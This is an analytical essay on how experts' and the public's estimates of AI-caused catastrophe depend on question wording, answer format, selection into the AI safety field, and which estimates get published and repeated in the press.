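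Answers to the same wording also change over time. The share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% on the general question fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, a change as large as most of the differences between wordings.

### What the catastrophe includes

"Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers futures ranging from one in which every human is dead to one in which billions of people are alive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them. Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that the survey team wanted to include outcomes that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction. She suspects the share is low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. Headlines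 that call the figure a "risk of extinction" therefore probably overstate what respondents meant.

The XPT, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests how much the definition can matter, because the same forecasters estimated the chances of two outcomes by 2100. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the median AI expert estimate was 12% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period and 3% that it would reduce the population below 5,000. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. The medians for the broader outcome were about four times as high as those for the narrower one among the experts, and more than five times as high among the superforecasters.

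The broader event is more likely than the narrower one, so the estimates can differ without anyone being wrong. The mistake is to quote an estimate of one as an estimate of the other. That changes the figure by a factor of four or five, which is probably more than non-response changed ESPAI's average.

Asking about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes can remove most of a disagreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about a later project with 22 people. The sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups also estimated the chance, over the next 1,000 years, of a set of outcomes that included the loss of at least half the population and a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics gave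 30% and the concerned group 40%.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Karger and colleagues also put the XPT's extinction questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that finds study participants. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both medians fell between the superforecasters' and the experts', and Karger first wondered whether the team had learned anything by asking the specialists.

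The team then went back to the same group with a list of ten events and their known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents estimated the chance of each catastrophe as "1 in X." The median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

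The estimate for AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, by a factor of 600,000. That drop would take almost 12 points off a scale score that runs from 0 to 16, enough to change which problems a person considers most important.

The experiment changed the answer format and the preceding examples at the same time. Format has some effect on its own. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk stated as a percentage as smaller than the same risk stated as a frequency, so "1 in 20" feels worse than "5%". Someone trying to express a faint worry would therefore give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. The paper also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which respondents had to do with the list of examples. Still, format alone seems unlikely to account for most of the drop.

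The examples probably affected answers more than the "1 in X" format did. In later work, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list and found that several people chose the lowest number on offer. These people may have meant "very unlikely" and relied on the list to judge which number expressed that. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader proposed separating the two effects by showing one group tiny probabilities written as percentages and another group "1 in X" examples that were all fairly common, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

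The lower answers aren't obviously better than the higher ones. The superforecasters gave natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, a 0.0043% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' estimate for all causes together, 1 in 15 million, is around 650 times smaller. The superforecasters' estimate may be too high, but the graduates' is so low for all known dangers combined that it looks more like an effect of the list than a considered opinion.

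### Does the experiment undermine the AI researchers' figures?

Grace doubts it, and gives several reasons in the FAQ.

She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and probably not 5%. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, but the graduates' answers show that something other than rounding can produce such a high figure. Their median estimate for extinction from all causes was 5% before they saw the examples and 1 in 15 million afterwards.

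Grace also asks what answers of 10% or 50% would mean if 5% really means less than 1%. Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question, so the argument supports the claim that a large share take the risk seriously. It gives less support to the median, which depends on the lower answers. Grace thinks it would be strange if many people truly put the risk above 10% and few put it near 5%, but a field divided between worried and dismissive researchers would produce that pattern.

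She also argues that if examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk would give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. Instead, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But this comparison is affected by self-selection. People who find the danger negligible have little reason to spend years thinking about it, so few of them will be in the group that has thought about it a great deal, regardless of how thinking affects their estimates.

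Grace also argues that the effect had been seen only once, as far as she knew, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. The second point is fair, but the first overlooks the experiment with the shortened list. Karger had described that experiment about a year earlier, and some of the public's answers in it again followed the examples.

AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, and the superforecasters' answers suggest that practice helps. They put the probability of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, so practised people can give very small numbers even when answering in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee made a similar point in the comments on the XPT announcement, adding that most of the experts already had views on the subject. Another commenter replied that the effect could be a hundred times weaker among experts and still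 change the estimates greatly.

AI researchers' answers on other subjects depend strongly on wording. In the 2023 survey, those asked to give a year for each probability expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task in 17 years. Those asked to give a probability for each year put it at 34 years. The date for automating every occupation, a similar-sounding milestone, was about 70 years later than the date for every task. These gaps are much smaller than a factor of 600,000, but they show that expertise in AI does not protect people from framing effects. Grace and colleagues accept that the rare-event effect might also apply to their participants, perhaps more weakly.

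The experiment gives good reason to distrust the exact figure of 5%, but little reason to replace it with one in several million. If the effect does apply to researchers, their answers to ordinary percentage surveys are too high.

### What someone may mean by "5%"

Some people who answer 5% may mean "small, I don't know". A commenter in *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that most machine-learning researchers have no belief about AI catastrophe that a probability would represent well, but give a number when pressed. Karger recounts that a podcast host asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist, and when the host asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

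Correcting for this kind of answer could lower the median a great deal. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. About a fifth of the sample therefore gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of this group presumably wrote exactly 5%. If two in five of them meant something smaller, the median would drop below 5%. For selection bias alone to account for the same drop, worried researchers would have to be about 1.4 times as likely as others to answer the survey. The two errors also add up, so if worried researchers were only 1.2 times as likely to answer, it would be enough for one in five of the group to have meant something smaller.

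The mean is much less sensitive to small answers. Even if everyone who answered between 5% and 10% really meant zero, it would fall only from 9% to about 8%. High round numbers can distort it more, because a person who has no idea may write 50%. If one respondent in ten did this but would have settled on 5% after an hour's thought, the mean would be 4.5 points too high. Rounding can also lower an estimate, as when someone who believes 7% writes 5%.

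### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did not ask for probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In the summer of 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", had a blank box for the answer. The team sorted 3,718 replies by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three per reply.

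Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control, accounted for 4.0%. Some of those replies may describe existential risk in other words, but the two categories together total at most 7%.

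*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by team member Karanam, answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the evidence, because the question allowed one answer and so recorded only what came first in each person's mind. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of a flood of fake news can be more worried about the fake news and still be concerned about extinction.

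ESPAI found the same pattern within one group. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Misinformation came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because it had the wrong goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. These respondents came from the same sample whose median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%, so that figure doesn't contradict the finding that 3% named existential risk as their top worry.

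Asking people whether they agree with a statement can make concern look stronger than it is, whereas an open question about their top worry makes it look rarer. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Agreeing with that statement is easy and doesn't commit anyone to a probability.

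The 3% is still hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 5%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than most people would expect from misinformation. If researchers believed the 5% and worried in proportion to expected deaths, more of them would surely have put extinction first. People rarely worry that way, so this doesn't show that the researchers were insincere. It does suggest that many of them weren't firmly committed to the 5%, and AI Impacts itself advises treating the survey's forecasts as rough estimates.

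## Do people join AI safety because they expect catastrophe, or come to expect it there?

Both probably happen, but nobody has collected the data that would show how much each one matters. People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. That whole difference could arise because worried people are more likely to join, or because people become much more worried after joining. The few studies that bear on whether learning about AI risk changes people's estimates mostly find small effects, and selection could explain some of those too.

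### The safety leaders' 25%

The February 2026 survey of safety leaders went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The 59 published estimates of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people gave 70% or more, and nobody gave less than 5%.

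Respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. So some of the 25% may come from outcomes that respondents themselves wouldn't call a catastrophe.

The organisers warned that their respondents were a self-selected group, probably tilted towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention.

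Readers who commented on the results were more worried about who had been invited. One argued that the organisers had drawn heavily on a single outlook, common around effective altruism and its shared offices, which the reader guessed made up about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The same reader objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then presented the results as what the field's leaders think. An organiser accepted the first point as fair for an event about existential risk, but replied to the second that many attendees had probably finished the survey before reading the memos. That dispute was mostly about which problems deserve more money, and the memos are less likely to have changed anyone's probability of extinction.

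Another reader listed five groups outside that circle, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Adding more people from these groups would not obviously lower the median, because academics would probably lower it but pause campaigners would probably raise it.

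Another comment concerned people who are never counted as part of the field. Someone who worries about the harm AI does now, and doubts that human-level AI is close, will often call themselves an AI ethicist and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The average for people in "AI safety" can therefore exclude those who spend their careers on the dangers of AI but don't expect catastrophe.

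### How strong would selection have to be?

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI researchers in general gave a median probability of catastrophe of 5%. A simple model shows how strongly people's estimates would have to affect whether they join AI safety for the median among those who join to be 25%.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.944 and a probability of 25% has −1.099, a gap of about 1.85. The calculation assumes that log-odds among AI researchers follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The middle half of any normal distribution covers 1.349 standard deviations. The safety leaders' middle half, from 14% to 50%, covers 1.82 units of log-odds, so σ is 1.82/1.349, or about 1.35. This assumes for now that the wider field has the same spread as the safety leaders.

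Next, let a person's chance of joining AI safety rise as some power, a, of their odds. If x is the person's log-odds, then

chance of joining ∝ (p/(1 − p))^a = e^(ax)

To get the distribution of opinion among those who join, multiply the original distribution by this chance:

e^(−(x − m)²/2σ²) × e^(ax)

Completing the square turns the product into a constant times

e^(−(x − m − aσ²)²/2σ²)

This is another normal distribution with the same spread. Its centre has moved up by aσ². For selection to produce the entire gap,

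1.85 = a × 1.35²

so a is about 1. Twice the odds means about twice the chance of joining.

When a probability is small, it nearly equals the odds, so a power of 1 means people join roughly in proportion to how likely they think catastrophe is. People who choose careers partly by the scale of the problem, as 80,000 Hours recommends, would lean this way. If 1% of AI researchers move into safety, the model implies that even very worried researchers usually work on something else. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% has less than a 0.1% chance of moving, one at 5% has a 0.4% chance, and one at 50% has an 8% chance.

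This would still make people above 5% about ten times as likely to join as people below it, a much larger selection ratio than the 1.5 Paul Christiano guessed for answering ESPAI. But a career is a much bigger commitment than a 16-minute questionnaire, and people have far more reason to consider their beliefs about AI before choosing one.

The model comes close to some figures that were not among its inputs. It implies a mean of 9% among AI researchers, matching ESPAI's result on its general question about long-run outcomes, and a mean of 31% among safety leaders, whose actual mean was 34%. It is less accurate for low estimates, predicting that about five of the 59 leaders would give less than 5%, when none did. People with low estimates seem to be scarcer at the summit than they would be if the likelihood of joining AI safety rose smoothly with a person's estimate, perhaps because hardly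 anyone below some threshold joins or because the organisers hardly ever invite them.

The weakest assumption is the spread of opinion in the wider field. AI Impacts' results web page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives means from 14.4% to 19.4% for ESPAI's three extinction questions. The question with no time limit had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 in log-odds. With that spread, the power needed is only about 0.3, so someone with twice the odds would be only 25% more likely to join. But selection of this kind leaves the spread unchanged, so the middle half of the safety leaders' answers should run from about 6% to 63%. The actual range was much narrower. If opinion in the wider field really varies that much, something else must have made the leaders' answers more alike, such as the guest list or years of reading the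 same arguments.

The full power of 1.85 doesn't need explaining either. The leaders answered a broader question than the AI researchers did, and answered it more than two years later. Those differences account for part of the gap between the two groups, and explaining the rest takes a smaller power.

Becoming a leader at a summit also takes several steps: joining the field, staying in it, rising to prominence, receiving an invitation, and agreeing to publication. In this model the powers at successive steps add up, so they could total 1 without any single step looking especially biased. For example, the power could be 0.4 for joining and 0.2 each for staying, rising and receiving an invitation.

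### Learning fits the same numbers

Now suppose that opinion has nothing to do with joining. Entrants start with the same median as everyone else, 5%, and the arguments they read then multiply each person's odds by 6.3, which adds 1.85 to their log-odds. The log-odds are still normally distributed with the same spread, but the median probability is now 25%. This is exactly the distribution that selection produced.

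Mixtures fit equally well. Each row of this table ends at the leaders' 25%.

| Power (a) | Someone with twice the odds is | Median on joining | What happens to people's odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as likely to join | 45% | They fall by about 60% |
| 1 | twice as likely to join | 25% | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as likely to join | 12% | They multiply by 2.5 |
| 0 | no likelier to join | 5% | They multiply by 6.3 |

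In the top row, very frightened people join AI safety and become less afraid while working in it. Someone who saw them only afterward might assume that the work had made them more afraid.

Neither mechanism works on people who answer exactly zero, since any multiple of zero odds is zero. In 2019, 11% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents assigned zero probability to human-level machines having a neutral or bad effect on humanity.

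People who join AI safety may raise their estimates of catastrophe for reasons other than good arguments. A common complaint online is that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the danger being large, which gives them a reason to keep their estimates high. The usual replies are that few people who wanted money or fame would choose AI safety, and that AI developers have the opposite incentive to play the danger down. Both replies are reasonable, but neither rules out that incentives affect researchers' estimates. People also tend to drift towards the opinions of those they work with, whoever pays them. So even clear evidence that estimates rise after people join would not show whether they had learned more about AI or adopted their colleagues' views.

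### Do people who think about it more expect worse?

Grace and colleagues found that the median answer to ESPAI's extinction questions was 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about them. The difference is 0.63 in log-odds, about a third of the gap between AI researchers and safety leaders.

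That difference, a third of the way to 25%, may not come from learning alone. Grace and colleagues caution that "people who think a lot may do so because they are concerned". The difference also disappears on the general question about long-run outcomes, where both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. The group that had thought "a lot" included 1,113 people, about two in five respondents, and most of them presumably do ordinary machine-learning research.

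Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference, which cannot be correct as printed. They say 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought less. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, but the adjacent table lists it as 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes are inconsistent in the opposite direction. Only 41% of the people who had thought more reportedly gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, yet their median is listed as 15%.

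Swapping the 71% and the 41% removes both contradictions and fits the overall result that 38% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. With the printed figures, fewer than 3% of the roughly 970 people between the two groups could have done so, which is implausible when the groups on either side are at 34% and 71%. After the swap, the figure for the people in between is about 37%, between 34% and 41%.

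The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped two numbers. Grace and colleagues printed the same table in their 2024 preprint, so the mistake, if it is one, predates the journal version. They have made the anonymised answers public, and anyone citing the 71% should first recompute it from those.

If the exchange is right, 41% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave at least 10%, against 34% of those who had thought about it a little. Selection could easily account for a difference this small. People who gave at least 10% would only need to be about 1.35 times as likely as the rest to have thought about it a lot rather than a little.

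### What a lecture changed

Kestin and Soares asked the same people twice, which ESPAI could not do. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 about his book, in which he argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Attendees gave their estimates on an anonymous form before and after the event by choosing one of seven probability bands.

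Among the people whose two forms Kestin and Soares could match, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 54 (61%) chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Previous familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
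| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level", by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Hearing the case for danger can raise people's estimates, most of all among people who haven't heard it before. The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people, each of whom may have moved down only one band, and Kestin and Soares rightly call the evidence for it weak.

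The whole audience's estimates rose by about 0.26 in log-odds after a single hour, a seventh of the gap between AI researchers and safety leaders. Newcomers' estimates rose by about a quarter of the gap. A career in the field involves many more hours, but the effects may not keep adding up, since people who had already heard a great deal moved much less. Some of the newcomers' rise may have been politeness towards the speaker, and nobody surveyed them again a month later.

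Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk, which is awkward for the learning explanation. If reading about AI risk permanently raised estimates, well-read attendees should have arrived with higher ones than newcomers. Perhaps the effect of first hearing the arguments wears off. Another possibility is selection. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are probably more worried than most newcomers, so comparing them with well-read attendees would hide a real effect of reading.

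Self-selection into the audience was probably strong. Before the talk, 93% of the matched attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward. In a July 2023 poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, as did only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The groups also differ in age and survey date, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the three-point rise after the talk was much smaller than the 23-point gap between attendees and voters beforehand.

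### Classes, vocabulary and reading

In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), Hirabayashi and colleagues found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI expected AI to overtake humans sooner than other students did, and were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The class may have persuaded them, but students who already think AI will transform the world also have more reason to take it.

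*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey by Severin Field, raises the same difficulty. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS conference papers, and received 111 responses. He asked respondents how well they knew several terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

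People who knew AI safety terms worried more. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research.

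That may be true, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion, and the safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of it. They made up 9% of respondents, and most came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship to which Field sent the survey directly. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27. They also knew the safety terms far better than anyone else. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was about 1.9 standard deviations above everyone else's, they alone would produce a correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion. The correlation would then mostly show that safety researchers know their field's terms and worry about its subject, which is equally consistent with selection and learning.

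The most worried respondents, however, knew slightly less about the technical concepts of ordinary machine learning. If studying safety makes people more afraid, then by the same reasoning studying machine learning makes them less afraid, but the undergraduates' answers suggest the opposite. It seems more likely that people with different opinions study different things.

Field's survey also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of where AI is heading, or, as a control, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the control article had much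 the same effect as the warnings.

Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, so each text had around 20 readers, and Field could have missed a moderate effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read. Still, the result suggests that one good essay wouldn't raise a machine-learning researcher's estimate to the level of the safety leaders'. Field suspects that people's views on AI are part of a larger outlook, in which AI is either a tool under human control or an agent that may escape it, and that a single argument rarely changes that outlook.

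AI researchers' other beliefs about AI seem stable too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' respondents had also taken part in the 2016 ESPAI, and their forecasts of when AI would reach human level had not changed significantly on average by 2019. This is the closest thing to a long-run record of individual researchers' opinions, but it covers timelines, not the risk of catastrophe, and ends before the advances that led many people to reconsider their views.

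People who already worry about AI sometimes become less worried. In the 22-person project that Karger described, where sceptics debated people who were concerned about AI, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. That reason concerns the world's response to AI, and the three had very likely learned nothing new about AI itself.

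### The data that would separate them

The model's two explanations differ in one number, the median estimate on the day people join. If it is close to 25%, selection explains nearly all of the high estimates in AI safety, and if it is 5%, learning does. A training programme in AI safety could ask applicants for their estimates before they read anything, then ask again at the end of the course and a year or two later. It wouldn't need many people. Even if the changes in trainees' estimates varied as widely as the leaders' opinions do, the average change among 50 trainees would have a standard error of about 0.19 in log-odds, while the expected change would be 1.85 if learning were the only cause.

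AI changes in the meantime, so the programme would also need a comparison group whose members follow the news but don't take the course. Rejected applicants would be an imperfect comparison, because selectors may favour applicants who are already worried. A programme with too many good applicants could admit borderline applicants by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers. Apart from chance, any later difference between the two groups would come from the course or what it led to.

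No training programme appears to have published anything like this. Asking safety researchers to recall what they believed before they joined would be easier, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so the answers would understate how much their views changed after joining.

Data on joiners would not be enough to answer this, because people also leave. Suppose the field's entrants have a median estimate of 17% and never change their minds, and people who give catastrophe twice the odds are 19% more likely to stay. The median among those who remain would rise to 25%. A survey comparing newcomers with veterans would then show estimates rising with experience, as if people were learning, only because less worried people had left at higher rates. People who find the situation hopeless may also leave, which would lower the median.

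Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left AI safety. People who resign from AI companies out of fear sometimes say why in public, but a safety researcher who gradually stops believing in the danger and takes another job has little reason to announce it.

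## Which estimates and arguments get published and repeated?

People who think the risk of AI catastrophe is negligible rarely publish a probability, so collections of published estimates skew high. The 37 usable figures on one public list have a median of 20%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 ESPAI. Some selection runs the other way, because people with high estimates may keep them private or state lower ones in public. Selection probably also affects which arguments get published, so judging the arguments instead of the numbers would not avoid it.

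### Who writes down a number

*Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) collects all the probabilities Aird could find for human extinction and similar outcomes. He warned that the people who make such estimates are usually those most concerned about the subject. In an online discussion around the same time, he described two selection effects. People who work on existential risks care enough to produce a number, while many others have never formed even a vague guess. Readers then pay more attention to the specialists, because everyone else has spent so little time on the question. But many people have spent little time on it because they think the risk is low, so paying more attention to specialists favors higher estimates.

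The person Aird was talking to paid attention only to people who had shown they could reason seriously about weird futures, and knew of nobody like that who put the risk below 10%. Aird named several people from his database who probably put it below 10%, including the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who had given at most 1% for an AI catastrophe this century. He also objected to the rule. Aird had never shown that he could reason seriously about tax policy, because he thought other subjects mattered more. Someone convinced that tax policy is overwhelmingly important could dismiss him for that, and would end up hearing only from people who already agreed.

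Writers also repeat a few estimates far more often than the rest. Aird guessed that most of his readers had seen figures from an informal 2008 survey of only 13 researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. Those figures were part of the reason he changed careers. So people can enter the field partly because of a much-repeated estimate, and they may then publish estimates of their own. Beard and colleagues found in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that researchers on existential risk often cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

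### What the lists contain

Volunteers maintain an online list of well-known people's p(doom) values, which had 39 entries in late 2026. The entries for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are "more than 0%". The median of the other 37 is 20%, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Only four of the 37 (11%) are below 5%, whereas 42% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance.

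If the list were drawn from AI researchers and selection alone explained why its estimates differ from theirs, people at 5% or above would have to be about six times as likely to get onto it as people below 5%. This ratio describes the size of the gap rather than measuring selection, because the list was never a sample of AI researchers and includes two technology journalists and a live streamer. The people listed were also estimating different things. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, estimated the probability of extinction within a decade, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, assumed that someone builds superintelligence.

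People with very low estimates often don't express them as percentages. Grady Booch, a software engineer, compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, compared it to the chance of an asteroid wiping us out. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun says any estimate is a wild guess and that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone collecting percentages has to convert remarks like these into numbers or leave them out.

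People with high estimates can each supply several figures, and which one gets quoted makes a large difference. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Soares's book, quotes the first figure, while Axios quotes the second. AI Impacts' collection of estimates lists the philosopher Toby Ord twice, with 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and 20% assuming that something more intelligent than humans arrives this century.

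Some repeated estimates also contain errors. The volunteers date an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to 2025, but it comes from an interview he gave in 2011. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about 10% to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. That figure probably belongs to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who gave 10% as his own estimate while interviewing Pichai. When someone asked why readers were voting the post down, a commenter suggested that a range starting at 10% leaves out many people.

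### What the press repeats

Nobody seems to have counted which probabilities of catastrophe journalists repeat. On one day in September 2026, Axios published two articles that both quoted Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Amodei saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and the other article reported that he saw a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

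There is better evidence on whom journalists quote about AI in general. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts* counted mentions in major news outlets, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned scholars in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars received none. Citation counts had no detectable relation to media mentions, but the 16% of scholars with industry ties received 65% of the mentions. Some journalists admitted to the researchers that they reuse quotations from other outlets' articles, so an estimate that appears once can easily appear many times.

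A small number of reporters write much of the coverage. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample from four British and American outlets over 11 years.

None of this shows whether the press favours high or low estimates. If a few people supply most of the quotations, the bias depends on who they are. In the 2019 data, most of them worked for employers that were selling AI. Those data also end before p(doom) became a common topic in the news.

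Researchers and critics disagree about the tone of AI coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that dystopian stories have far outweighed utopian ones, and quotes the writer Matthew Hutson, who thinks people naturally engage more with threatening news. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews several studies and finds that coverage is generally positive and led by industry. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed three leading American daily newspapers and found a cautious tone and more coverage of everyday uses and current effects than of speculative futures.

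These findings are compatible if most articles about AI never mention extinction and the few that do quote people with high estimates. A reader who searches for p(doom) would then see a much more alarming sample than someone who reads a newspaper.

A documentary can produce the same effect by trying to be balanced. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a recent film gives equal standing to Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She is right that pairing people this way doesn't show how many others agree with each of them. Yudkowsky's estimate, above 95%, is at the high end even of the volunteers' list. But counting opinions can't establish her stronger claim, that the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side.

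### High estimates that stay private

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, research centres at Oxford and Berkeley, and the funder Open Philanthropy, and some had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or 38%. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons:

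| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | about 40% |

Bensinger warned that people's views might have made them more or less likely to respond, and advised against drawing strong conclusions. He also thought some respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he considered the risk high. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, includes the mean from the 44 respondents in its *List of p(doom) values* but gives neither warning.

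Aird compared the results of Bensinger's survey with roughly 15 earlier estimates, most from people at the same organisations, and found that Bensinger's ranked about fourth highest. He had expected the results from a group of 44 people to fall near the middle. The survey may have attracted unusually pessimistic people, or optimists may be more willing to publish their estimates, which would have made the earlier public figures too low.

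Bensinger favoured the second explanation. He argued that a scientist sounds sober when calling a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like a crank when calling it likely. People with high estimates may also worry about causing panic or encouraging a race to build AI. Optimism about AI may go along with optimism about public debate, since both can come from a belief that the world is fairly competent. A commenter reported noticing only afterwards that they had given lower probabilities than usual to people who might find high ones off-putting.

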